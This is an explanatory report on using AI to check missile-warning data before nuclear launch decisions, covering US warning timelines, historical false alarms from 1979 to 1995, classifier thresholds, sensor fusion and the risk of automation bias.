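# Using AI to check threat data before nuclear decisions, and the risk of relying on it too much

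## How a missile warning is checked before it reaches a head of state

Nuclear-armed states watch for missile attack with satellites and radars. Data from these sensors passes through several layers of military staff before it reaches the head of state or government who can order a response. The sensors and staff are part of the state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support the leader's decision and transmit orders. The system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not happening, or miss a real attack by failing to report it or wrongly dismissing it. Staff guard against both errors through validation, which means checking whether a reported threat is real before passing it on or acting on it. They may have only minutes to do this.

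Military planners and outside analysts have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) as an extra check on missile warnings. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, while keeping a human "in the loop" wherever the president's decision was at stake (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, infer from official documents that AI will take on data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or intelligence sources into one assessment, to cut false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. No public record shows AI validating a warning in a real nuclear crisis, so arguments for and against it rely on history, conventional war, experiments and models. A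 central worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

The value of an extra check depends on the existing checks and how long they take. Most public information about these checks concerns the United States.

### From launch to the president

If Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, their engines would burn for three to five minutes, the warheads would coast through space for up to twenty minutes, and re-entry would take less than a minute (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*). Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would detect the engines' heat almost at once.

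According to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, ground stations then process the data and send it immediately to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs that warns of attack on North America. They send it at the same time to Strategic Command in Omaha and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would also send out any launch order. During processing, the system judges whether a heat reading indicates a missile by comparing its infrared signature with those from earlier launches, as Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

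*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives approximate times in minutes for the steps that follow. These are a specialist's estimates, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's plume and sends the data to the warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
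| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon transmits it and crews authenticate it |
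| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

In this sequence, the president is on the call before the radars have detected anything. The assessment at four minutes is based on infrared data and whatever intelligence is available. Knight-Boyle also puts radar detection at about ten minutes after launch, and notes that a president could order a nuclear strike before any radar data arrives.

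Accounts differ on how the president is alerted. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might call the president directly, even on the president's mobile phone. C. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, told Knight-Boyle that staff first bring in advisers to test the initial report, then more senior people, and the president only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the commander or the Pentagon's duty director would probably bring in the president immediately.

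Missiles from a submarine leave less time at every stage. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic weapons. For submarine missiles, the exact time depends on where the submarine is. The warning chain is also somewhat shorter. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater reported that coastal radars could detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch and sent their data directly to all four main command posts, while the northern radars that watched for ICBMs reported only to NORAD. But submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full system might work only for the first few minutes of a larger attack. Blair added that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, in which case the warning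 chain would never start.

Nearly all warnings are resolved long before a president hears of them. At the time of the Senate inquiry, the command posts used three kinds of conference call. A missile display conference examined the sensor data, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, over detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences, two of them caused by faults or mistakes in NORAD's systems. No missile attack conference had ever been held.

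### What Strategic Command's rules require

The most detailed public rules for checking a missile warning are in SI 534-16, a Strategic Command instruction on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. It dates from September 2011, and a newer version may have replaced it. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, by the institute's director, Hayes (2026), goes through it point by point (Hayes and Hays are different people).

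The instruction divides warning into three tasks:

- **Detection** means identifying an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against the known satellites and a background of noise: aurora, solar glare, interference.
- **Discrimination** means analysing the event's direction, location and other features to separate what threatens US interests from what does not.
- **Notification** means sending the results to command centres, with the who, what, when and where that a decision needs.

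Validation is a separate human duty. NORAD's commander validates and assesses anything that might threaten North America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the process during the Cold War. While the Pentagon opened a conference, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world at once, then quickly told everyone on the line whether a launch was a threat.

In its instruction, Strategic Command links the system's performance on each of the three tasks to the number of anomalous reports it produces. It calls this relationship "adjustable" but says "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The same instruction repeatedly requires that warning be "unambiguous". Hayes considers this requirement close to delusional because real information usually arrives degraded. The two statements are consistent only if "unambiguous" is a target, and a president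 who took it as a description of the report they had received would be badly misled.

There is no public figure for how often staff must sort out an ambiguous report today, and Hayes found no modern equivalent of the Cold War conference counts. Staff at Buckley, the Colorado base whose control station processes the satellite data, may see six to twenty missile launches on a quiet shift, and recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

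### False alarms against missed attacks

In simplified terms, each detection gets a score for how closely it resembles a missile launch, and operators adjust the threshold above which it is reported. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real launches but reporting more harmless heat sources, and raising it does the reverse. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" and traced the many harmless detections of 1979 and 1980 to the need for a system sensitive enough to miss nothing. An AI filter would also need a threshold, which someone would have to choose.

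Staff need better information to reduce both errors together. The United States has long sought it through dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, to detect the same event. The satellite detects the heat of a burning engine, and the radar bounces radio waves off the object itself. Solar glare might resemble an engine plume in satellite data, but the radar would not detect a missile.

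In a hypothetical example, two sensors with independent errors each catch 95% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If staff act only when both sensors report an attack, false alarms fall to 0.01% of those occasions, but staff catch only about 90% of real attacks. If they act when either sensor reports one, they catch 99.75% of attacks, but false alarms rise to about 2%.

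The drop to 0.01% holds only if the errors are independent. A cause that misleads both sensors, or corrupts their data after the two streams are combined, can undo it. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD spokesmen said in 1980 that random failures in computers and communications equipment put false information into the system perhaps two or three times a year. A second infrared satellite viewing the same plume from a different angle can help locate the missile much more accurately, but it does not add a second detection principle, because both satellites detect heat.

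The second kind of sensor is also not always available. Under the 2011 instruction, a sensor system earned the top rating, green, if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. Hays points to a gap in coverage to the south, where the United States gave up radars in Texas and Georgia that had faced that way.

It is not quite clear how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline and with Hays's view that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Agreement between sensors probably determines how confident the warning teams can be, rather than whether the president gets a call.

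Regional commanders, by contrast, use "assured" warning (the instruction's term), accepting more false reports in order to get each report as fast as possible. They do so because theatre warning covers missiles aimed at forces and allies within one region, which arrive very quickly. The warning serves mainly to get people under cover, and a needless run to a shelter does far less harm than a needless nuclear launch. The rules also treat missing a real missile as the more serious error. A theatre unit must immediately cancel a false report, but failing to release a report of a real missile counts as a "mission failure".

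Theatre units have one small safeguard against false reports, called two-action release. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. This guards against accidental releases but not errors of judgement. The same operator performs both actions, so it is not a two-person rule. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action, so the safeguard may be missing when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

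Regional and global warnings rely on the same infrared satellites and the same control station at Buckley. Hayes fears that trouble at the regional level could spread to the global system and grow there within minutes.

### Why the minutes are so few

Much of the time pressure comes from the option to launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes it as the option to fire American ICBMs before Russian missiles destroy their targets, about thirty minutes after the Russian launch. If the warning proves false, nobody can countermand the order afterwards.

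In Blair's timeline, the last American ICBM leaves its silo at about 27 minutes, when the first Russian warheads may already be arriving. The president has roughly seven minutes to deliberate, and any extra time for checking either shortens that deliberation or delays the launch until the silos may be gone.

This deadline applies only to missiles in silos. In the same timeline, American submarines begin to fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already exploded on US soil, and bombers based in the United States begin their attacks eight to twelve hours after the launch. A president who waited could lose land-based missiles but would still have submarines at sea, which Hays calls the most survivable part of the force.

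American officials have argued for decades over whether to fire on warning. A declassified 1968 Strategic Air Command history, held by the National Security Archive, suggested that doing so was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at ICBM bases. A Carter administration critique in the same collection accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. It argued that haste makes a president more likely to fail to answer a real attack or to respond to a false one.

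The United States does not disclose whether it would fire on confirmed warning, after the first explosions, or only once the whole attack is over, an ambiguity that Hays describes as deliberate. (Hays reserves the phrase "launch under attack" for firing after the first explosions, which is not how NTI uses it.) Hays also suggests that if AI made the warning data clearer, more advisers could confer for longer before the president had to choose. The deadline would stay the same, because it depends on the missiles' flight time.

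### Warning from intelligence

Sensor warning begins when a missile is launched. Intelligence about preparations for an attack may come hours or days earlier and requires a different kind of judgement. Hensley and colleagues distinguish "strategic" indications, which intelligence staff gather by watching an adversary's missile activity, from "tactical" ones, which sensors supply after launch. The 2011 instruction similarly defines strategic warning as notice, expected to come from intelligence sources, that hostilities may be imminent. Confusingly, it also uses "strategic" for sensor reports of missiles heading for North America.

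There may be no intelligence warning before an attack. In 2015, Hensley and colleagues thought North Korea's mobile launchers and camouflage could mean that infrared satellites give the first sign of one. According to Knight-Boyle, a call to the president becomes more likely if intelligence supports the sensor data, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with the adversary. That is reasonable, since a real attack is more likely then too, but staff would also be less likely to doubt a false alarm during a crisis than on a quiet day.

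Far less is public about warning in Russia and China. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as comparable to the American one, a vast Cold War network of ground, space and airborne parts under a single decision-maker. They describe China's as much simpler, and say China can deploy new technology quickly because it has no Cold War hardware to refit. These descriptions of whole command systems do not show how either country weighs a satellite report against a radar track, or how many minutes its leader would have to decide. Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should show one another their warning procedures, since they lack even a shared vocabulary for discussing them.

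## False alarms of the past and what exposed them

Discussions of nuclear warning often cite four false alarms: two at NORAD, in November 1979 and June 1980; one in the Soviet Union in September 1983; and one in Russia in January 1995. The American cases are documented in memos to the president, a Senate inquiry and a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The other two have had no comparable public inquiry, and much of what people repeat about them comes from interviews and memoirs.

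### November 1979: a simulated attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning display showed a large Soviet missile attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern looked real because it came from a test scenario simulating such an attack, which had entered the live system. NORAD's computers automatically sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

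The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the call that would include the president. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert. But in a report that the White House military aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but his account is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event.

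Brown also explained that a mismatch between NORAD's display and the sensors exposed the alarm as false. The satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but neither the satellites nor the radars built to detect those missiles had picked up anything, and the radars were working normally. Staff noticed the mismatch in about a minute and firmly judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, of which the test data ran for three.

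According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers was running, and its output crossed into the regular warning display in a way that nobody could explain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months, investigators still could not reproduce the failure. In a letter held by the Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD got a separate test centre after the alarm, at a cost of $16 million.

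### June 1980: a faulty chip

To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater explained that the circuit was in the communications equipment, after the computers that analysed the sensor data. The outgoing messages were therefore wrong even though the analysis was correct.

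The fault first appeared on 28 May, when a display at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody raised an alert. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the longer alarm of 3 June. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false number, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and soon afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

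The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screen, which received its information by another route. When the Strategic Air Command called, NORAD's staff said they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see what the caller was looking at.

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The upgrade set off a standard precaution, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

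On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. Engineers had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it failed to identify the error at once, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. A NORAD chronology, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, records a formal finding of no attack about three and a half minutes after the first false display. The false numbers kept coming for ten minutes after that, and the Strategic Air Command stood down only after 17 minutes. (GAO lists this alarm as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that it stayed below that level.)

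The 46-cent chip is the probable cause, but this is not fully proven. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

The best-known story about these alarms is also the hardest to date. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes also points to that date. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, when the false displays began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a chip that printed 2s would produce a number like 2,200. The account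 is secondhand, since Gates was recalling what Brzezinski had told him.

Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war, while GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". On the published record, the senators were right about missiles, since nobody came near ordering a launch. GAO's description fits the bombers better, because the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. He was instructed only afterwards to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

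### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes an alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983 at a warning bunker outside Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. Relations with the West were tense, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported an American launch, then four more.

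Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that a real American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would have taken minutes longer to pick up real missiles, so this was weak evidence at first and became good evidence only once the missiles should have come into view.

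*Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, traces the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected off cloud tops. The system's designers had been proud that a computer, not an operator, decided whether a signal was a launch. Engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

The false alarm, its cause and Petrov's report to his superiors are fairly well established. Accounts of his reasoning and of how long the doubt lasted rely largely on his own memory, because the incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. The date is not quite settled either, since a semi-official Russian history puts the incident in July, perhaps by mistake. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the attack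 as real.

### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. In the usual account, the crews saw a fast, multi-stage rocket climbing from the Norwegian Sea and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

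The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for consulting his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Yeltsin's own statement supports only that he received the alert and consulted his commanders, though later retellings often have him minutes from ordering a strike. He made the statement during an unpopular war in Chechnya, and sceptics have wondered how much of it was for show. Russia has published no inquiry that would settle the matter.

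### The faults behind the alarms

Each of the four alarms had a different kind of fault. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two smaller incidents that happened on consecutive days in March 1980. On the first day, the computer of a new radar under test mistook a simulated target for a real one. On the second, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Nine days later, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

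| Fault | Examples | An automated check that would probably have agreed | An automated check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data mistaken for live data | NORAD, 1979; the radar and ground station, March 1980 | One that reads only the contaminated data | One that compares separate sensor feeds and knows the test schedule |
| Faulty hardware | NORAD, 1980 | One that accepts the incoming message as accurate | One that compares each outgoing message with the data behind it |
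| Natural signal resembling a launch | Soviet Union, 1983; a US radar in Greenland that picked up echoes from the moon, 1960 | One built on the same idea of what a launch looks like | One that predicts reflections, or waits for a different kind of sensor |
| Real launch misread | Kuril Islands, 1980; Russia, 1995 | Any sensor, since there really was a rocket | One that has the launch notice, or a longer track |

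The 1979 data would have been the hardest for a sophisticated program to reject on its content. It was designed to resemble a Soviet attack, so a system trained to recognise one would probably have confirmed it with high confidence. A much simpler program could have flagged the mismatch in seconds by comparing NORAD's display with the direct sensor feeds. That would have saved little time, because staff noticed the mismatch within about a minute anyway, and most of the delay came between noticing it and reaching an official judgement.

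Direct feeds would have been less help in March 1980, because the false data entered at the radar and at the satellite ground station. Any program that accepted either feed as true would have made the same error. This is a shared fault, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate checks wrong together. In the Australian case, the users recognised the mistake immediately because they had received 72 hours' notice of the test and warning lights were on in the command centre. A program would have needed the same information to recognise it.

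For the faulty chip, where the check was made mattered more than how sophisticated it was. A program that examined only the sensor analysis would have missed the fault, because the analysis was correct. NORAD eventually added programs that traced each message from input to transmission and a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving. It also stopped using the attack format for line checks. None of these changes required a machine to judge whether an attack was plausible. The failure of the hurried fix on 6 June also shows that a check can itself be faulty.

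In 1983 an automated check had already run and failed to catch the false alarm. A better program might have calculated where sunlight would reflect off clouds at that hour and discounted the signal. A second program that also failed to account for those reflections would have confirmed the false alarm without adding any information.

A real rocket poses a different problem because the sensors are right. An infrared satellite and a radar would both have reported the Norwegian launch correctly, so even dual phenomenology could not have shown that it was harmless. A program with Norway's notice could have matched the launch's time and place at once. Without the notice, staff had to wait for a better track. Staff also had to wait during the Soviet training launch in 1980, when the call ended after five minutes, once they had placed the impact in Kamchatka.

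### Human judgement and the second sensor

According to American records, sensors deserve much of the credit for exposing the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Staff could reject the display because working satellites and radars showed nothing. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked well, which is also the lesson people usually draw from Petrov. But Brown also wrote that duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because there were no sensor indications.

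An alarm on 3 October 1979 shows how human judgement and a second sensor work together. A West Coast radar reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. It had detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call, bringing in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Departing from the procedure took judgement, but that judgement relied on a second sensor of the same kind as the first.

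Petrov's is the only one of the four main cases in which a person clearly judged the alarm false before a second sensor confirmed it. But his reasoning is hard to use as a model. His main argument was that a real attack would be massive, and in November 1979 NORAD's display showed a massive attack that was not real. An officer there who applied his rule would have taken the false attack for a real one. The rule could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack if the first few launches appeared on the screen before the rest.

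People also prolonged some of the alarms. On 6 June 1980, the bomber crews stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended, although everyone involved knew that the same equipment had falsely indicated an attack three days before. The Strategic Air Command could defend this as caution while the displays were still malfunctioning, but the response was slower than the sensor data justified.

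### The alarms missing from the record

The known false alarms include only those that became public, and all of them ended safely, so they cannot show how often one would end badly. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD kept no record of false messages from faulty equipment before June 1980. The six-second alarm of 28 May became public only in 2012, and the Soviet alarm of 1983 remained secret for years. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures in the American warning system had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Comparable records from Russia and China are not public.

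The circumstances were also mostly favourable. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The errors in 1979 and 1980 were exposed because the sensors detected no launches, but during a missile test they would have detected real ones.

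These false alarms cannot show whether the people or the machines would have recognised a real attack, because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right each time, and so would a program that always answered "false". In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

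## How AI can check warning data

Computers have helped to check missile warnings for decades. According to Hays, by the 1970s American warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter, and early-warning radars filtered their returns automatically. Programs of that era followed rules that engineers wrote, whereas a machine-learning program derives its rules from labelled examples, such as past missile launches and false readings.

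AI could take on at least five tasks between the sensor and the commander. Each needs different data and fails in its own way.

### Removing false tracks

A warning satellite records hot spots, and software joins successive ones into a track, the apparent path of one moving object. Most tracks do not come from missiles. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that US Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Operators discard nearly all the false tracks themselves, so very few become false alarms at a command post.

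These figures imply only five or six real events a month, yet Buckley's staff may see six to twenty launches on one quiet shift. The two counts probably measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough indication of the workload.

A machine-learning filter compares dozens of measurements of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, with logs of past events, then labels the track as real or false. It typically fails when a real missile flies unlike anything in the logs. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, a defence company developing such a filter, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that developers must add new and modified foreign weapons to the training examples. Until they do, the filter is least reliable against an adversary's newest missiles.

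### Scores and thresholds

This kind of filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It gives each track a score, say from 0 to 1, and passes on those at or above a chosen threshold.

The table uses invented numbers for 100 real launches and 120,000 false tracks, which is the Space Force's ratio.

| Threshold | Real launches missed, out of 100 | False tracks passed on, out of 120,000 |
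|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 48,000 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 12,000 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2,400 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 240 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 means operators see 9,600 fewer false tracks, but the system misses four more launches. Even in the last row, false tracks outnumber real launches by almost three to one, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the track is a real launch.

Astronomers faced the same choice with ATLAS, a survey for asteroids that might hit the Earth. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) reports that the classifier caught 97–99% of real objects when it let through 15% of the false ones. Letting through more than about 10% helped little, while letting through 2% or less made the classifier miss far more real objects. The astronomers accepted the extra false detections because missing an asteroid was worse, and a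 later screening step could remove the false ones. Missile-warning staff also prefer false detections to missed ones, but they have only minutes for the later screening.

How the software handles low-scoring tracks also matters. Stengel said that Northrop Grumman's software would still show operators a track that did not look like a real missile, so that a person could decide. Sodders says the aim is to sharply reduce the number of false events that operators see. These two accounts are in tension, because operators can't catch a mistake if the software hides the track, but they have just as many tracks to check if it only labels them. One compromise would be to put doubtful tracks in a separate list, though operators may not have time to read it in a crisis.

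### Matching infrared signatures

Once a track looks like a missile, a program can try to identify the type from the brightness of the engine's plume over time, perhaps at several infrared wavelengths. Different engines burn for different times and at different intensities, and the brightness changes when one stage burns out and the next ignites. The program compares the brightness curve with a library of earlier launches and reports the most likely missile and how well it matches. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests using such matching to judge whether a warning is credible.

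American ground stations were already comparing signatures in 1980, so machine learning would refine an existing check. It might help most when clouds hide the first part of the burn or the satellite sees the plume from an unusual angle.

Heat sources on the ground and reflected sunlight complicate the match. Fire-detection satellites have the same problem. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), their standard programs look for spots hotter than the local background, then apply fixed rules to remove sun glint and hot surfaces. Newer programs also learn from the surrounding scene. A warning system with that ability might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, if its training examples had included similar reflections.

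A new missile may match nothing in the library, or match the wrong entry. A short burn also gives the program less data to compare. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites Defense Department studies showing that designers could build long-range missiles whose boosters burn out in less than a minute. Even a perfect match identifies only the rocket, and the same rocket may carry a nuclear warhead, a dummy warhead for a test or, in some cases, a satellite.

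### Finding faulty sensors

Equipment faults caused several past false alarms. To catch these faults, a program can learn the normal readings from each sensor and communication line and flag departures from them. Agahi points out that operators could then recognise when a faulty sensor had caused a warning. The faulty chip of June 1980 would have been a good candidate for this kind of check, since it changed the numbers at random.

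A real attack would also produce very unusual readings, so a program that has seen only peacetime data could flag the first minutes of an attack as a malfunction. Designers can reduce this risk by relying on evidence about the equipment, such as its temperature, its response to a test signal or a mismatch between a message and the data behind it. The program could also make the opposite error and accept false data as real. The simulated attack of November 1979 came from working equipment and had the format of valid data, so a search for malfunctions might have found nothing wrong.

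Hays lists routine diagnostics of early-warning sensors among the low-risk uses of AI. That seems right when the diagnostics are used to schedule repairs. During an alarm, however, a message that the sensor is probably broken could lead staff to dismiss a real attack, so the diagnostic program would matter as much as any program that looks for missiles.

### Linking reports from different sensors

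Dual phenomenology works only if the satellite and the radar have detected the same object. To check this, a program uses the satellite's infrared track to predict where the missile should be when it comes into the radar's view, and compares the prediction with the radar's measurement. The program works from the times, positions and velocities that each sensor reports, along with the likely error in each.

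A standard test of whether two sensors have detected the same missile divides the gap between the two positions by their combined uncertainty. Suppose the infrared track predicts a missile's position to within about 20 km, and the radar detects an object 15 km from that position with an error of 1 km. The combined uncertainty is √(20² + 1²), or about 20 km, so the result is 0.75, and the two reports could easily come from one missile. A gap of 60 km would give 3, which makes it unlikely that they do.

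The test becomes much less useful if many missiles fly close together. If ten missiles left silos a few kilometres apart, each radar track might fit several infrared tracks, and the program would have to find the best overall set of pairs. It could merge two missiles into one or count one missile twice. It could also pair a false infrared track with unrelated radar clutter, which would look like confirmation by two kinds of sensor. Someone has to decide how large a gap to accept, and a generous limit makes such false pairs more likely.

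Engineers can combine finished tracks from each sensor, or pool the raw measurements before any track exists. Pooling can reveal faint objects that neither sensor would detect alone. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion based target recognition systems* lists better identification of real targets and fewer false alarms from decoys among the benefits of combining sensors. The drawback of pooling for nuclear warning is that the radar can no longer serve as a separate check on the satellite once the program has used the satellite's infrared data to interpret the radar's returns. A system could keep both, using pooled data to find objects and separate tracks to confirm them.

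### Adding intelligence reports

The broadest task is to combine sensor tracks with intelligence, much of which is text. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) could extract places, times and military units from this text, compare them with the tracks and write an assessment that lists its sources.

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is a good example of where AI might help. Norway's launch notice apparently never reached the radar crews. A program with access to diplomatic messages could have found the notice and shown the original to the duty officer, who could have checked it in seconds.

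A written assessment of an adversary's intentions is much harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns of confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content. A model might invent a launch notice or attach a real one to the wrong launch, which could lead staff to dismiss a real attack. Another typical failure is counting one source several times. If three agencies repeat the same informant's claim in different words, a program may treat their reports as three confirmations unless it traces each one to its origin.

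### Measured performance

The most relevant public result comes from Northrop Grumman's Space Force project. According to Sodders, a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Reim writes in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the figure applies to the Space-Based Infrared System's satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day.

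Cutting false tracks by 80% would save a lot of work, but at the Space Force's ratio, about 240 would remain for each real event. The software would therefore be a first filter, with most of the sorting still to do.

The zero missed events are hard to interpret because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If real events were as common in the study as in daily operations, it included only about 83. A program that misses none of 83 real events could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With no misses in 10,000 real events, the limit would be about 0.03%. Sodders also does not say whether the developers tested the software on tracks kept out of its training.

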